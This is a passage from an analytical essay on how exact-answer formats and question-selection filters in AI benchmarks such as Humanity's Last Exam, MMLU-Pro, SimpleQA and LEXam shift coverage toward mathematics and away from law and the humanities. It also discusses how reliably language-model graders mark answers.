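MATH has mostly numerical answers, so Chandak and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, where many answers are in words. They first had to find the questions that made sense without answer options. They had DeepSeek v3 rate all 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions and kept about 5,500, discarding those like "Which of the following is correct?" They then drew a sample of 800, balanced across subjects. Two of the researchers checked each sampled question by hand to confirm that it was specific and had only one correct answer, and 493 passed. They also checked the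 GPQA Diamond questions this way.

At the same rate, about 3,400 of the 12,000 questions in the whole pool, or 28%, would have passed. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since numerical questions made up a larger share of the pool than of the balanced sample.

Both stages favoured quantitative subjects. DeepSeek v3 kept more of the questions in engineering, mathematics, physics and chemistry, because more of them have numerical answers. The researchers corrected for this when they drew the balanced sample, but the imbalance returned when they checked the questions by hand, and the number of questions in law, psychology and history fell significantly. The shift is unlikely to be a quirk of one filter, because it appeared both when a language model chose the questions and when people did.

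For the questions that remained, the researchers marked 800 responses on MMLU-Pro and 792 on GPQA Diamond by comparing them with the key, often using a calculator or a web search. In answer matching, the better language models agreed with a human marker about as closely as the two humans agreed with each other. Without options, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model reached 60%. Answer matching also cost less than the extra text that models tended to write when they had options to consider.

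Neither the human graders nor the models had to know whether the answer key was right. The study therefore shows that language models can compare answers about as well as people can. This result covers only questions that passed the filter, so it provides the least evidence about law, psychology and history, where the filter removed the most.

### When comparing is harder than checking

Having a key does not always make grading easier. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a task where the answer is a graph, a set of points joined by lines, in which the shortest route between two given points has a certain length. Suppose the shortest route from A to B must have three steps, and the key stores the simplest solution, a chain from A to C to D to B. A model draws the same chain with an extra point E attached to C. Its graph is correct, because the shortest route from A to B still has three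 steps, but it does not match the key.

A grader could not store every correct graph, because one can always add more points. Even with a long list, it would have to decide whether the model's graph is the same as a stored graph with the points renamed, which is the graph isomorphism problem. Chandak and colleagues call this problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. Nobody has proved that it is NP-hard, but no known method is guaranteed to be fast for all large graphs. Checking the response directly is much simpler. A program starts at A, marks every point one step away, then every point two steps away, and so on, and records how many steps it takes to reach B.

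A machine can check some answers using only the question. If a question asks for a prime number above 1,000, for example, a program can test whether the answer is prime and greater than 1,000. Such questions are common in mathematics and programming. There is no exact test for how a court should read an ambiguous contract, so a grader needs an answer key or has to make its own judgment.

### Accuracy by subject

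Evidence from the sciences doesn't support the idea that graders do best in mathematics and worse as answers become wordier. Li and colleagues collected 3,989 questions at university or competition level, had a model answer them, and had people decide whether each response agreed with the key. They then tested language models as graders on the same responses. The table gives the share of responses that each of three graders marked correctly when it could read the full response and write out its reasoning. xVerify-9B-C was trained specifically to grade, and the other two are general models.

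| Subject | xVerify-9B-C | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.8% | 85.4% | 81.1% |
| Physics | 94.0% | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| Chemistry | 96.2% | 92.6% | 85.3% |
| Biology | 90.0% | 84.3% | 62.3% |

All three did worse in mathematics than in physics or chemistry. The specially trained graders were too strict in mathematics. The four xVerify models accepted only 54% to 65% of correct responses there, against at least 90% in each of the other subjects. This is probably because the same mathematical answer can be written in many forms that look nothing alike. Some general models did poorly in biology but the trained one did much better, which suggests that training can fix part of the problem.

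These results make it less plausible that tests lean toward mathematics because machines grade it best. People who write mathematics questions can avoid the grading difficulty by asking for a whole number, so the figures may overstate the problem for a test like FrontierMath. But chemistry seems at least as easy to grade as mathematics when there is a clear answer key.

*VerifyBench* does not cover law or the humanities, where the evidence is more limited. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested a grader on questions about statutes, each with an official answer. The grader agreed with human markers on 88.3% of responses. It rejected another 10.8% that the humans had accepted, and accepted the remaining 0.9%, which they had rejected. As a result, the tested model scored 62.1% with the grader and 72.0% with the human markers. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific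 than the official answer. The human markers did not need legal expertise, because they had the official answer and the relevant documents.

Agreement is harder to interpret when the key is a longer explanation. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) gave a grader an expert's answer to each question and asked it to score responses from 0 to 5 by how many of the main teaching points they covered. Its agreement with expert markers was 0.655 on weighted kappa, another measure that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. This is not directly comparable with Scott's π for right-or-wrong marks. The grader was also judging how much of the expert's answer appeared in the response, rather than whether the two answers were the same.

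*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) compared GPT-4o's marks with those of people on Japanese school tests. On Japanese language items, the correlation between the two sets of marks across models was close to zero. Four items are too few to show that machine graders fail at language and literature, but the result is a reason to test them more thoroughly on those subjects.

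### Where answer matching stops

Answer matching improves on string comparison and algebra software by allowing questions whose answers are names, terms or short statements. A historian can ask for a treaty, a chemist for a compound, and a lawyer for the rule that a statute lays down, without prescribing the exact wording. Yet Chandak and colleagues removed 307 of the 800 questions in their sample, even though language models were available to grade them. Better matching would not have made these questions usable, because the faults were in the questions and their answer keys.

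Some of these questions could be kept if the key were longer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* finds that judges with only a key give low scores to correct answers that the key leaves out. Averaging several judges' scores does not help, since they all use the same incomplete key. Chandak and colleagues suggest storing a list of correct answers for such questions. This would work for a question that asks for any one cause of a disease with five recognised causes.

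For the merger between the duopolists, the answer key would have to accept both "approve" and "refuse", because competent economists defend each. Then any response that reached a decision would pass, including one that got the prices wrong. If the key accepted only "refuse", a grader that followed its instructions correctly would fail a careful argument for approval.

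## How the selection of questions shifts the mix of subjects

The merger question never reaches HLE's grader, because no author could supply the stored answer the exam requires. Every field loses some questions this way, but the mix of subjects changes only if some fields lose a larger share than others and no later step offsets the difference. HLE is a good place to look for such a change, because its makers published how many questions remained after most steps.

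### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

HLE contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly, and these went to expert reviewers. HLE's makers and contributors later published a version of the paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It adds that 6,000 candidates remained after the experts had reviewed and refined the submissions. From these, the organisers and a group of trained reviewers approved the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

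About 19% of attempts therefore got past the models, and the reviewers let through about 46% of what they received. One question could account for several attempts, though. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged authors to change details such as the number of options and try again.

Six models attempted each text-only question: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview. Because o1-mini and o1-preview could not read images, only the other four attempted questions with pictures. An exact-match question could qualify only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could answer correctly, since a single correct choice might be luck.

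The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, and people with more accepted questions were listed higher. Contributors therefore had good reason to write many questions that were likely to be accepted.

Mathematics makes up 41% of the final set. Biology and medicine together account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics for 9%, humanities and social science for 9%, chemistry for 7% and engineering for 4%. The remaining 9% is labelled "other".

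These shares determine how much an improvement in each category raises the overall score. A model that improves by ten points in mathematics gains 4.1 points overall, while the same improvement in humanities and social science adds 0.9. The smaller categories also give noisier results. Humanities and social science has about 225 questions, and at least a dozen of HLE's most common subjects, including law, philosophy and art history, seem to belong there. That leaves fewer than 20 questions per subject on average. If a model gets about half of 19 law questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way, compared with about 3 points for the same accuracy on the roughly 1,025 mathematics questions.

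### A simple model of selection

Suppose that authors in field i have sᵢ ideas for questions, and that each idea passes the first step with probability pᵢ₁, the second with probability pᵢ₂, and so on. The expected number of questions left at the end is

nᵢ = sᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × pᵢ₃ × …

and the field's share of the test is nᵢ divided by the total for all fields. For two fields A and B, the ratio between them is

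n_A / n_B = (s_A / s_B) × (p_A₁ / p_B₁) × (p_A₂ / p_B₂) × …

A step that removes the same share of questions from both fields leaves this ratio unchanged, even if it removes 81% of all questions.

Suppose algebra and contract law each start with 1,000 question ideas. Four in five of the algebra ideas can be given one checkable answer, but only one in five of the law ideas can. After that, questions from both fields are equally likely to be selected.

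| Step | Algebra | Contract law |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas for questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Can be given one checkable answer (80% and 20%) | 800 | 200 |
| Defeat the models (20% in both) | 160 | 40 |
| Win the reviewers' approval (40% in both) | 64 | 16 |
| Share of the final test | 80% | 20% |

The format has turned equal numbers of ideas into a four-to-one ratio of questions. But the test would also have 64 algebra questions and 16 law questions if algebra had 1,600 ideas, law had 400, and half the ideas in each field could be given a checkable answer. Someone who sees only the finished test can't tell which case produced it.

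HLE has about 4.6 times as many questions in mathematics as in humanities and social science. Mathematicians may have submitted 4.6 times as many questions, or they may have had twice as many ideas, each 2.3 times as likely to have a checkable answer. Phan and colleagues do not report attempts or submissions by subject, so we can't tell from their paper how much of the difference came from selection.

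Even a full record of submissions would not show the format's full effect on the mix of subjects, because the format also affects who submits. A law professor who reads that HLE prohibits open-ended questions may decide not to take part. Suppose that this halves the number of law ideas to 500. The final test would then have 64 algebra questions and 8 law questions, or 89% and 11%. An analyst who saw twice as many algebra ideas as law ideas in the record might attribute the difference to a lack of interest among lawyers, when the format had caused it.

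The same model also fits steps taken after a question set is published. For instance, in *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) repaired faulty HLE questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could reliably settle what was correct.

### How the difficulty filter affects the mix

The difficulty filter, which appears neutral between subjects, is more likely to reject a multiple-choice question than an exact-match one. If none of the six models can answer a five-option question and each guesses independently, the chance that all six are wrong is 0.8⁶, or 26%. The chance that exactly one is right is 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or 39%. The question passes only 66% of the time, even though the filter allows one lucky guess. An exact-match question with an answer that is hard to guess would pass almost every time.

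Question writers could reduce this disadvantage by offering ten options, which raises the chance of passing to 89%, or by trying the five-option question a second time, which raises it to 88%. Models also don't guess independently, so a question passes easily if they all tend to choose the same wrong option. Still, some guesses evidently got through, since the *Nature* version reports higher scores on HLE's multiple-choice questions than on its exact-answer ones.

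Phan and colleagues describe the multiple-choice rule in two ways. According to their appendix, all models but one had to get the question wrong, but according to the main text, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. If one of six models correctly answers a text-only question with five options, the average is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing, so the question passes both rules. If one of four models correctly answers a five-option question with a picture, the average is 25%, so the question passes the appendix's rule but fails the main text's.

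This bias affects the mix of subjects only if multiple choice is more common in some subjects than in others. It is plausibly more common in judgment-heavy subjects, because researchers use the format when they cannot make a question fully closed-ended. Phan and colleagues do not break down the two formats by subject, but their totals limit the possible shares. Mathematics would make up 22% of the exact-match part of HLE if all the multiple-choice questions were in mathematics, and 54% if none were. Humanities and social science could make up anywhere from 0% to 12%.

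The filter can also favour subjects with disputed answers. A model counts as failing whenever its answer differs from the key, even if the key is wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the models can solve 80% of sound questions and almost never match a faulty key. In a field where 5 of 100 keys are faulty, 19 sound questions and 5 faulty ones pass, for a total of 24. In a field where 15 are faulty, 17 sound questions and 15 faulty ones pass, so the total rises to 32 and nearly half are bad. Reviewers might have corrected this later, but they spent only a few minutes on each question.

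Mathematics may also have made up a large share of the questions because the models of the day were bad at it. The launch scores allow a rough check. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used in the filter, scored 18.6% on text-only mathematics questions and 5.2% on text-only humanities questions. If the organisers had also removed the questions o3-mini answered correctly, they would have lost more mathematics than any other subject. Based on its text-only scores, the share of mathematics would have fallen from 41% of the published set to about 38%, and that of humanities and social science would have risen from 9% to about 10%.

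The mix of subjects therefore depends on when the questions were filtered, though one extra model would have changed little. The effect could be much larger now that a model has solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier. A filter that used such a model would reject most of the short-answer mathematics that experts could write in an afternoon, and might leave a test in the same format with relatively more history and law.

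### Comparing HLE with a multiple-choice test

Tests in other formats help to separate the possible causes. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists the subjects covered by five of the general-knowledge benchmarks that AI companies cite most, and concludes that all five focus heavily on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). That is an overstatement for MMLU, which by the paper's own figures is 33% STEM and 44% humanities and social sciences. It is clearly true of GPQA Diamond, which is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. Both tests are multiple-choice, so offering answer options does not guarantee a broad range of subjects. GPQA's makers wanted science questions and would have got them with or without answer options.

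MMLU-Pro is a more useful comparison because it grew out of MMLU and is also multiple-choice. It was meant to include more questions that require reasoning, and the paper describes mathematics and physics as reasoning-focused subjects and history and law as knowledge-heavy ones. About 48% of MMLU-Pro is in STEM, compared with 33% of MMLU. The two tests sort their subjects a little differently, but since they share an answer format, most of this 15-point rise must come from what MMLU-Pro was meant to test.

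HLE goes further. The table groups the published shares so the two tests can be compared. The last two columns leave out mathematics and show how the rest of each test divides by subject.

| Subject group | MMLU-Pro | HLE | MMLU-Pro without mathematics | HLE without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11% | 41% | | |
| Physics, chemistry, engineering | 28% | 20% | 31% | 34% |
| Biology, medicine, health | 13% | 11% | 15% | 19% |
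| Computer science and AI | 3% | 10% | 3% | 17% |
| Humanities, social science, law | 30% | 9% | 34% | 15% |
| Business and other | 15% | 9% | 17% | 15% |

The combined share of physics, chemistry and engineering falls from 28% to 20% of the whole test, and rises only from 31% to 34% of the part outside mathematics. HLE therefore leans toward mathematics much more than toward quantitative science. If exact answers favoured quantitative subjects in general, one would expect these three to gain more, so something other than the format probably accounts for much of the lean toward mathematics.

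The share of questions in humanities, social science and law falls by more than half even when mathematics is left out, so an emphasis on mathematics cannot fully explain the drop. Differences in labelling cannot fully explain it either. HLE's organisers may have put some law questions under "other", but the last two rows' combined share of the non-mathematical part still falls from 51% to 31%.

One would expect this if it were hard to meet HLE's rules in contested subjects. But HLE differs from MMLU-Pro in other ways. Its questions are new, the best models had to get them wrong, and volunteers wrote them for prizes. A quarter of them are also multiple-choice, so this is not a clean comparison between formats either.

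The best evidence that the format itself shifts the mix of subjects is still the experiment by Chandak and colleagues, who removed the options from existing questions, because the pool of questions and the people who wrote them stayed the same. The low share of the humanities in HLE also suggests that the format has this effect, but it is only a correlation. HLE's makers could learn much more by sorting their 70,000 attempts by subject and format.

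### Emphasis, volunteers and money

It is unclear how Phan and colleagues put their stated emphasis on mathematics into practice. Their instructions give reviewers no reason to mark mathematics questions more generously, and they relax the difficulty standard outside science. The emphasis may have affected whom the organisers invited or which candidate questions they approved, or it may just describe the final set. The *Nature* version mentions the stronger representation of mathematics and STEM in its discussion of limitations, which suggests that the organisers did not see the balance purely as an achievement.

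The organisers emphasise mathematics on the grounds that it tests widely useful reasoning, but this is open to question. Baack and colleagues point out that benchmark makers distinguish reasoning from knowledge without defining the difference, and tend to treat questions that need more specialist expertise as tests of deeper reasoning. Deciding whether the two duopolists should merge also takes reasoning, though much of it is weighing considerations rather than deduction. A test maker who thinks of reasoning mainly as logical and mathematical inference will collect fewer questions of this kind, whatever the scoring rule. But the scoring rule may encourage that view, since a model's reasoning errors are easier to show when there is a right answer to compare with.

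The clearest sign of the volunteers' influence on HLE's mix is the share of computer science and AI. Among questions outside mathematics, it is 17%, about five times the figure for MMLU-Pro. It seems unlikely that single correct answers are so much more common in computer science than in physics. A more probable reason is that people who work on AI were more likely to hear about the project and to want their names on the paper. If so, historians and lawyers may be scarce partly because fewer of them heard about it. The contributors came from 50 countries, but that is little evidence of which subjects they worked in.

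The interests of those who pay for benchmarks are harder to connect to the mix of subjects. Baack and colleagues studied 231 benchmarks that 11 AI developers cited when they announced new models in 2025. Of the benchmarks' authors, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. A company might prefer tests in subjects where its models improve quickly, as they have in mathematics. Scale AI, one of HLE's makers, has AI developers as customers.

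But these figures show only who employs the authors, not whether authors in industry choose more mathematics than authors at universities do. During 2025 the announcements also cited tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge less often, and tests in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks more often. If commercial interests shape benchmarks, they may by now be shifting them away from exact-answer mathematics. Funding remains a possible influence on HLE's mix of subjects, but there is no direct evidence for it.

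### Scoring habits across the field

HLE could be a special case, so it helps to look at how other test builders work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences, nearly all since 2020. The review examined construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A team of 29 experts recorded, among other things, which scoring methods each benchmark used.

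| Scoring method | Used at least in part | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Partial credit against a correct answer | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| A language model as judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Exact matching here is a way of scoring that includes multiple-choice tests, so it is much broader than the exact-answer format. Only 38.5% of the benchmarks asked for short written answers, and 13.2% asked for nothing else. The reviewers also did not always agree. On 46 papers that two people coded, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.524, where 1 is perfect.

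Bean and colleagues found that 46.4% of benchmarks included free responses of more than a few words. At most 30.1% can have used human raters or model judges, even if no benchmark used both, so at least 16% of all benchmarks accepted longer responses and scored everything without either. This can work well for computer code, because a program can run it, but matching an essay against a stored text would be a poor measure of the quality of its argument.

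The review shows that most test builders rely on answers that a machine can match, but it does not compare scoring methods by subject, so it does not show that this habit leads them to mathematics. Baack and colleagues found that 10 of the 15 benchmarks developers cited most widely test mathematics, either alone or with other subjects. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements they analysed. It comes from an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

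These two findings fit together, but convenience may explain the link as much as the need for exact answers does. Test builders often reuse existing material. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of benchmarks took material from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% used human exams and other existing sources. Baack and colleagues note that mathematics has annual competitions with established procedures for testing. A team that needs a hard test soon can download last year's problems, each with a numerical answer. A law essay exam comes with notes for the examiner instead, so someone still has to read and grade the essays.

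## What exact answers leave of law, medicine and the humanities

An exact-answer test can represent a field poorly by including few questions from it, or by including only questions that are narrower than the ones people in the field care about. Only 9% of HLE's questions come from the humanities and social sciences, but that figure doesn't show whether those questions are also narrow.

Giving a subject too little weight and testing only a narrow part of it are separate problems that need different remedies. Suppose a test has ten law questions, all about filing deadlines. Its makers could write ninety more about deadlines, or give the ten more weight in the overall score. Either change would make law count for more, but the test would still not measure whether a model can tell when a client should settle out of court.

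### Four questions in Humanity's Last Exam

One sample question that Phan and colleagues print for HLE gives the Hebrew text of Psalm 104:7. The task is to list the closed syllables, those that end in a consonant, in the Tiberian tradition, a pronunciation that medieval scribes recorded. A model has to know the rules that current scholars have worked out and apply them to each syllable. A list with one mistake earns nothing, so a scholar who classifies each syllable correctly 97% of the time would get credit for a 20-syllable verse only 54% of the time.

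But the question specifies which scholars to follow, so answering it doesn't require judging whose reconstruction of the pronunciation is most convincing. Hebraists have to make that judgment from manuscripts that may conflict, because nobody can listen to a medieval reader.

The table compares this question with three others from HLE, including the translation of a tombstone inscription mentioned in the University of Sydney commentary.

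| Question | What the answer takes | What someone in the field would also have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed syllables in Psalm 104:7 | Applying rules of pronunciation | Decide which reconstruction of the pronunciation to believe |
| Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone | Knowing an ancient language | Explain why the family chose that script, and for which readers |
| Tendons on a hummingbird's tail bone | Recalling a detail of anatomy | Judge from patchy counts whether a population needs protection |
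| Output of two competing firms | Calculation | Decide whether the firms should merge |

None of the four questions requires weighing considerations against each other. The hummingbird question also shows that a subject label can be a poor guide to what a question tests. It is listed under ecology but is about anatomy, and an ecologist could study how hummingbirds live for a whole career without needing the answer. Still, these are only four of 2,500 questions, and test makers may choose which examples to print because they are unusual.

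Some contributors tried to get more of their field into the exam. According to the University of Arkansas' *History Graduate Student's Submission to 'Humanity's Last Exam' Among Top Contributions*, Earth Anderson, a doctoral candidate in history, wanted HLE to include historiographical analysis, the study of how historians have interpreted the past. Demosthenes Patramanis, an Oxford philosophy lecturer who contributed two questions, says in Wadham College's *Wadham lecturer's questions part of Humanity's Last Exam for AI* that the point was not to trick models with odd phrasing. HLE's rules would let an author ask which of several historians first blamed a war on grain prices, but would hardly allow a question about whether grain prices caused the war.

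Invented examples from law and psychology show the same pattern. A law question might ask how many days a losing party had to appeal under a certain statute as of 2024. The lawyer's harder task is to tell a client whether an appeal is worth the money. A psychology question might ask how many of the 40 participants in Stanley Milgram's first obedience experiment continued to the highest voltage. Textbooks give the answer, 26, so the question would be too easy for HLE. A psychologist also has to judge what the behavior of those 26 shows about obedience, given that some of them may have doubted that the shocks were real.

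### Short facts on many topics

Exact-answer question sets can cover subjects other than mathematics, as SimpleQA does. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected its short factual questions, which were intended to stump GPT-4. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the original 4,326 questions to a cleaner set of 1,000. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of models, lists the topics of the cleaned set as science, politics, art, geography, sports, music and history. Law and medicine are not on that list, although many legal and medical facts would suit the format.

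The original set leaned toward science and technology. It also had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because the question writers had an incentive to produce many similar ones. Haas and colleagues reduced these imbalances by removing near-duplicates and sampling across topics and types of answer. Test makers can therefore fix a shortage of questions on a topic without changing the format, at least when they have thousands of questions to choose from.

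The questions remained narrow. Dates made up 32.8% of the original answers and people's names 24.1%, so more than half of the questions asked when something happened or who did it. In the cleaned set, an automatic classifier labeled only 3.7% of questions as needing reasoning and 7.3% as needing several steps. One of the multi-step questions asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. A model has to recall two birth dates and subtract to get 30 years. The question doesn't test whether the model can explain how the gap affected the marriage, which a biographer would want to know.

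Haas and colleagues compared sources and discarded questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources gave different answers, allowing a margin of 5% for numerical questions. These checks reduced the set from 1,218 questions to 1,073. They were right for a test of recall, since a model should not lose points for giving an answer found in a different encyclopedia. But they also removed material that might have interested a historian. When two records disagree about when a town was founded, a historian has to ask which is older, who wrote each one, and whether either writer had a reason to make the town look ancient.

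These sets are meant to test recall, so it would be unfair to call their focus on it a defect. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a later set, FACTS Parametric, in which every answer must have support in Wikipedia, so that the test covers facts that were probably in models' training data. But a high score on history questions of this kind is not evidence of skill at history.

SimpleQA does contain one element of judgment, which is deciding whether to answer at all. If a test has N questions and a model attempts A of them and gets C right, its score is the harmonic mean of C/N and C/A:

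F1 = 2C / (N + A)

A model that attempts 800 of the 1,000 questions and gets 500 right scores 1,000/1,800, or 55.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the cleaned test in 2025 with the same score. Haas and colleagues work at Google, which makes Gemini. One more attempt adds 1 to A and p to the expected value of C, where p is the chance of being right. The expected score therefore rises if p is greater than C/(N + A), which is half the current score.

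At 55.6%, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above about 28%. That may be a sensible threshold for a painter's birth date. But a doctor who was only 28% sure of a dose should look it up, and a lawyer might risk a guess in conversation that would be negligent in a written opinion. The formula sets the same threshold for every question, while a practitioner would adjust it according to how serious a mistake would be.

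Questions that require long answers do not necessarily test judgment. *Thomson* also describes a test in which models write long responses based on a supplied document. In one example, the document is about the law on medical marijuana, and the model must report what one court concluded. Three judge models score whether the response finds that conclusion and whether each legal statement comes from the document. The task requires careful reading, which lawyers need, but the model never has to decide whether the court was right.

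### Agreed answers in a disputed part of philosophy

In philosophy, questions with exact answers can test much more than recall, even on a topic where philosophers disagree about the main question. In Newcomb's problem, you may take either an opaque box alone or both it and a clear box that holds $1,000. A predictor with a good record has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

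According to causal decision theory, you should choose the act with the best consequences. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so you should take both, which gets you $1,000 more than taking one however accurate the predictor is. According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news about what you will receive. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000p dollars, and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000 dollars. The two are equal when p is 0.5005. Above that, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box.

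"At what accuracy does evidential decision theory become indifferent?" is a good exact-answer question because supporters of both theories will agree on the answer, and finding it requires understanding the theory well enough to turn it into an equation. The two camps don't agree on an answer to "Which should you take?"

Oesterheld and colleagues' dataset of questions about Newcomb-like decision problems separates questions with agreed answers from questions of attitude, on which decision theorists differ. Researchers can then measure how well a model understands the theories without marking it down for preferring one of them. HLE's ban on subjective questions would exclude the question about which boxes to take, but not the one about indifference. The Newcomb dataset includes both, but treats only the one about indifference as having a right answer.

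This is a lot, and about as much as exact answers can do for such a topic. They cannot measure how well a model argues for its own attitude. People who take one box like to ask those who take both why they are not rich. A philosopher who defends taking both needs a reply, and two philosophers with the same attitude may give replies of very different quality.

### Precise knowledge as a precondition of judgment

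In the newsletter *Humane Ingenuity*, Cohen objects that HLE implicitly defines intelligence as the ability to give correct answers to complicated questions. He notes that a test built on a global history database also uses question-and-answer pairs so that it can score each model numerically. But he accepts that the improvements AI companies report are real and impressive, and there is a good case for caring about them even in fields that depend heavily on judgment.

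The doctor treating the 82-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat might weigh everything wisely and choose apixaban as her anticoagulant. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day, but it drops to 2.5 mg twice a day if the patient meets two of three conditions: being at least 80, weighing no more than 60 kg, and having blood creatinine above a set level (a sign of poor kidney function). If she weighs 55 kg, she meets two of them, and a doctor who doesn't know the rule will prescribe double the recommended dose to a woman who has already had a bleeding ulcer. Similarly, a lawyer who gives excellent advice about an appeal but misremembers the deadline may lose the client the right to appeal.

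Suppose an AI system handles a case well exactly when it knows the relevant facts, with probability k, and weighs them well, with probability j. If the two are independent, it succeeds with probability kj. A system that knows the facts in half of all cases can't succeed in more than half of them, however good its judgment is. Low scores on exact-answer questions are therefore a warning of poor performance on cases, if the questions cover facts the cases depend on.

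Under this model, scores in the two formats might also rise together even if judgment does not improve. Two systems with the same judgment (j = 0.6) but different knowledge (k = 0.5 and k = 0.9) will handle 30% and 54% of cases well, so the more knowledgeable system does better on both kinds of test. Once all the leading systems know nearly all the relevant facts, they will differ mostly in j, and a test of k will no longer rank them.

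### Swiss law exams in two formats

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) provides data on how far scores do move together. The benchmark draws on 340 exams from 116 courses at the University of Zurich's law faculty. The original exams had 2,867 open questions, 398 multiple-choice and 363 true-or-false, so when these law professors could choose the format, about four questions in five were open. The finished benchmark has more closed questions (4,696) than open ones (2,841) only because the researchers generated several closed questions from each original.

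One part of the study used 385 questions with five statements each and varied how many answer options the models saw. Each option is a combination, such as "statements 1 and 4 are correct". Five statements can be true or false in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so the version with 32 options lists every possible answer and gives no clue to the right one. This makes it very close to an exact-answer question. A blind guess is right about 3% of the time.

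Seven models answered both these questions and the open ones. Scores on the open questions are out of 100, and the other columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Open questions | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 68.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.9 | 60.9 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 58.0 | 42.3 | 33.2 | 26.3 |
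| GPT-4o | 56.9 | 53.7 | 36.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9 | 57.5 | 44.1 | 36.9 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.5 | 58.6 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 16.0 |
| o3-mini | 48.1 | 50.0 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 17.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet take the top two places in the same order in every format, but the ranking below them changes. DeepSeek-V3 is third with 4 options and last with 32. GPT-4o is fourth on open questions and last with 16 options. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.75 between the open questions and the closed ones with 4 options, 0.89 with 8, 0.71 with 16 and 0.93 with 32.

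These high figures support the view that a model with better legal knowledge usually writes better legal answers. But there are only seven models, and two clear leaders raise the correlation without helping anyone choose among the other five. The closed questions also came from only ten courses, so some of the changes in rank may reflect the material rather than the format. Most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the link might be weaker among newer models with similar knowledge.

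The format also affected which area of law looked hardest. Fan and colleagues report that models did better in public law than in private law on the open questions, but the order reversed on the 16-option questions. Someone using the benchmark to decide where lawyers should trust a model least would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two formats. The two formats again used different questions, so the reversal may come partly from differences between courses.

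The open scores have their own problems because someone has to mark the answers. Three language models marked them using the professors' model answers as a guide, and each response got the lowest of the three marks. To check the method, three lawyers with Swiss master's degrees independently marked the same 50 responses from 0 to 10. Their marks differed from one another's by 1.95 points on average, with a correlation of 0.70. The standard errors of the open scores are only about half a point out of 100, but they reflect the choice of questions, not disagreement about what a good answer is.

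The researchers then left out each lawyer in turn and compared that lawyer's marks and the machine judge's with the average of the other two lawyers. The machine was closer to the average than the omitted lawyer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 responses in the three comparisons. This is impressive, but comparing marks with an average favours a marker who avoids extremes. When the researchers examined four models as individual judges, the gaps between model and human marks were largest where the lawyers disagreed most. The machine marks are therefore least trustworthy on borderline answers, where legal judgment matters most.

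Even the open questions are narrower than legal practice. The researchers tuned the marking instructions to reward answers structured like the professor's and to penalise false citations. A sound argument that the professor had not thought of might lose marks. The exam also gives the facts of the case, which a practising lawyer has to get from a client who may be forgetful or embarrassed. The correlation between the two formats may thus come largely from knowledge of the law, which earns marks in both.

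Of the models in the table, o3-mini also came top in HLE's launch results and GPT-4o came bottom. On the closed law questions they were roughly level, with GPT-4o slightly ahead in three of the four versions, and on the open ones GPT-4o led by almost nine points. HLE's result is partly an artefact, because GPT-4o was used to filter questions for difficulty and o3-mini was not. GPT-4o was also one of the three judges of the open law answers and marked generously, although using the lowest mark limits how much it could have favoured itself. But o3-mini's lead had already disappeared on the closed questions, which have a fixed answer key. A test with few law questions can therefore give a misleading impression of which models are good at law, even apart from how narrow those questions are.

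## How audits treat checkable and contested questions

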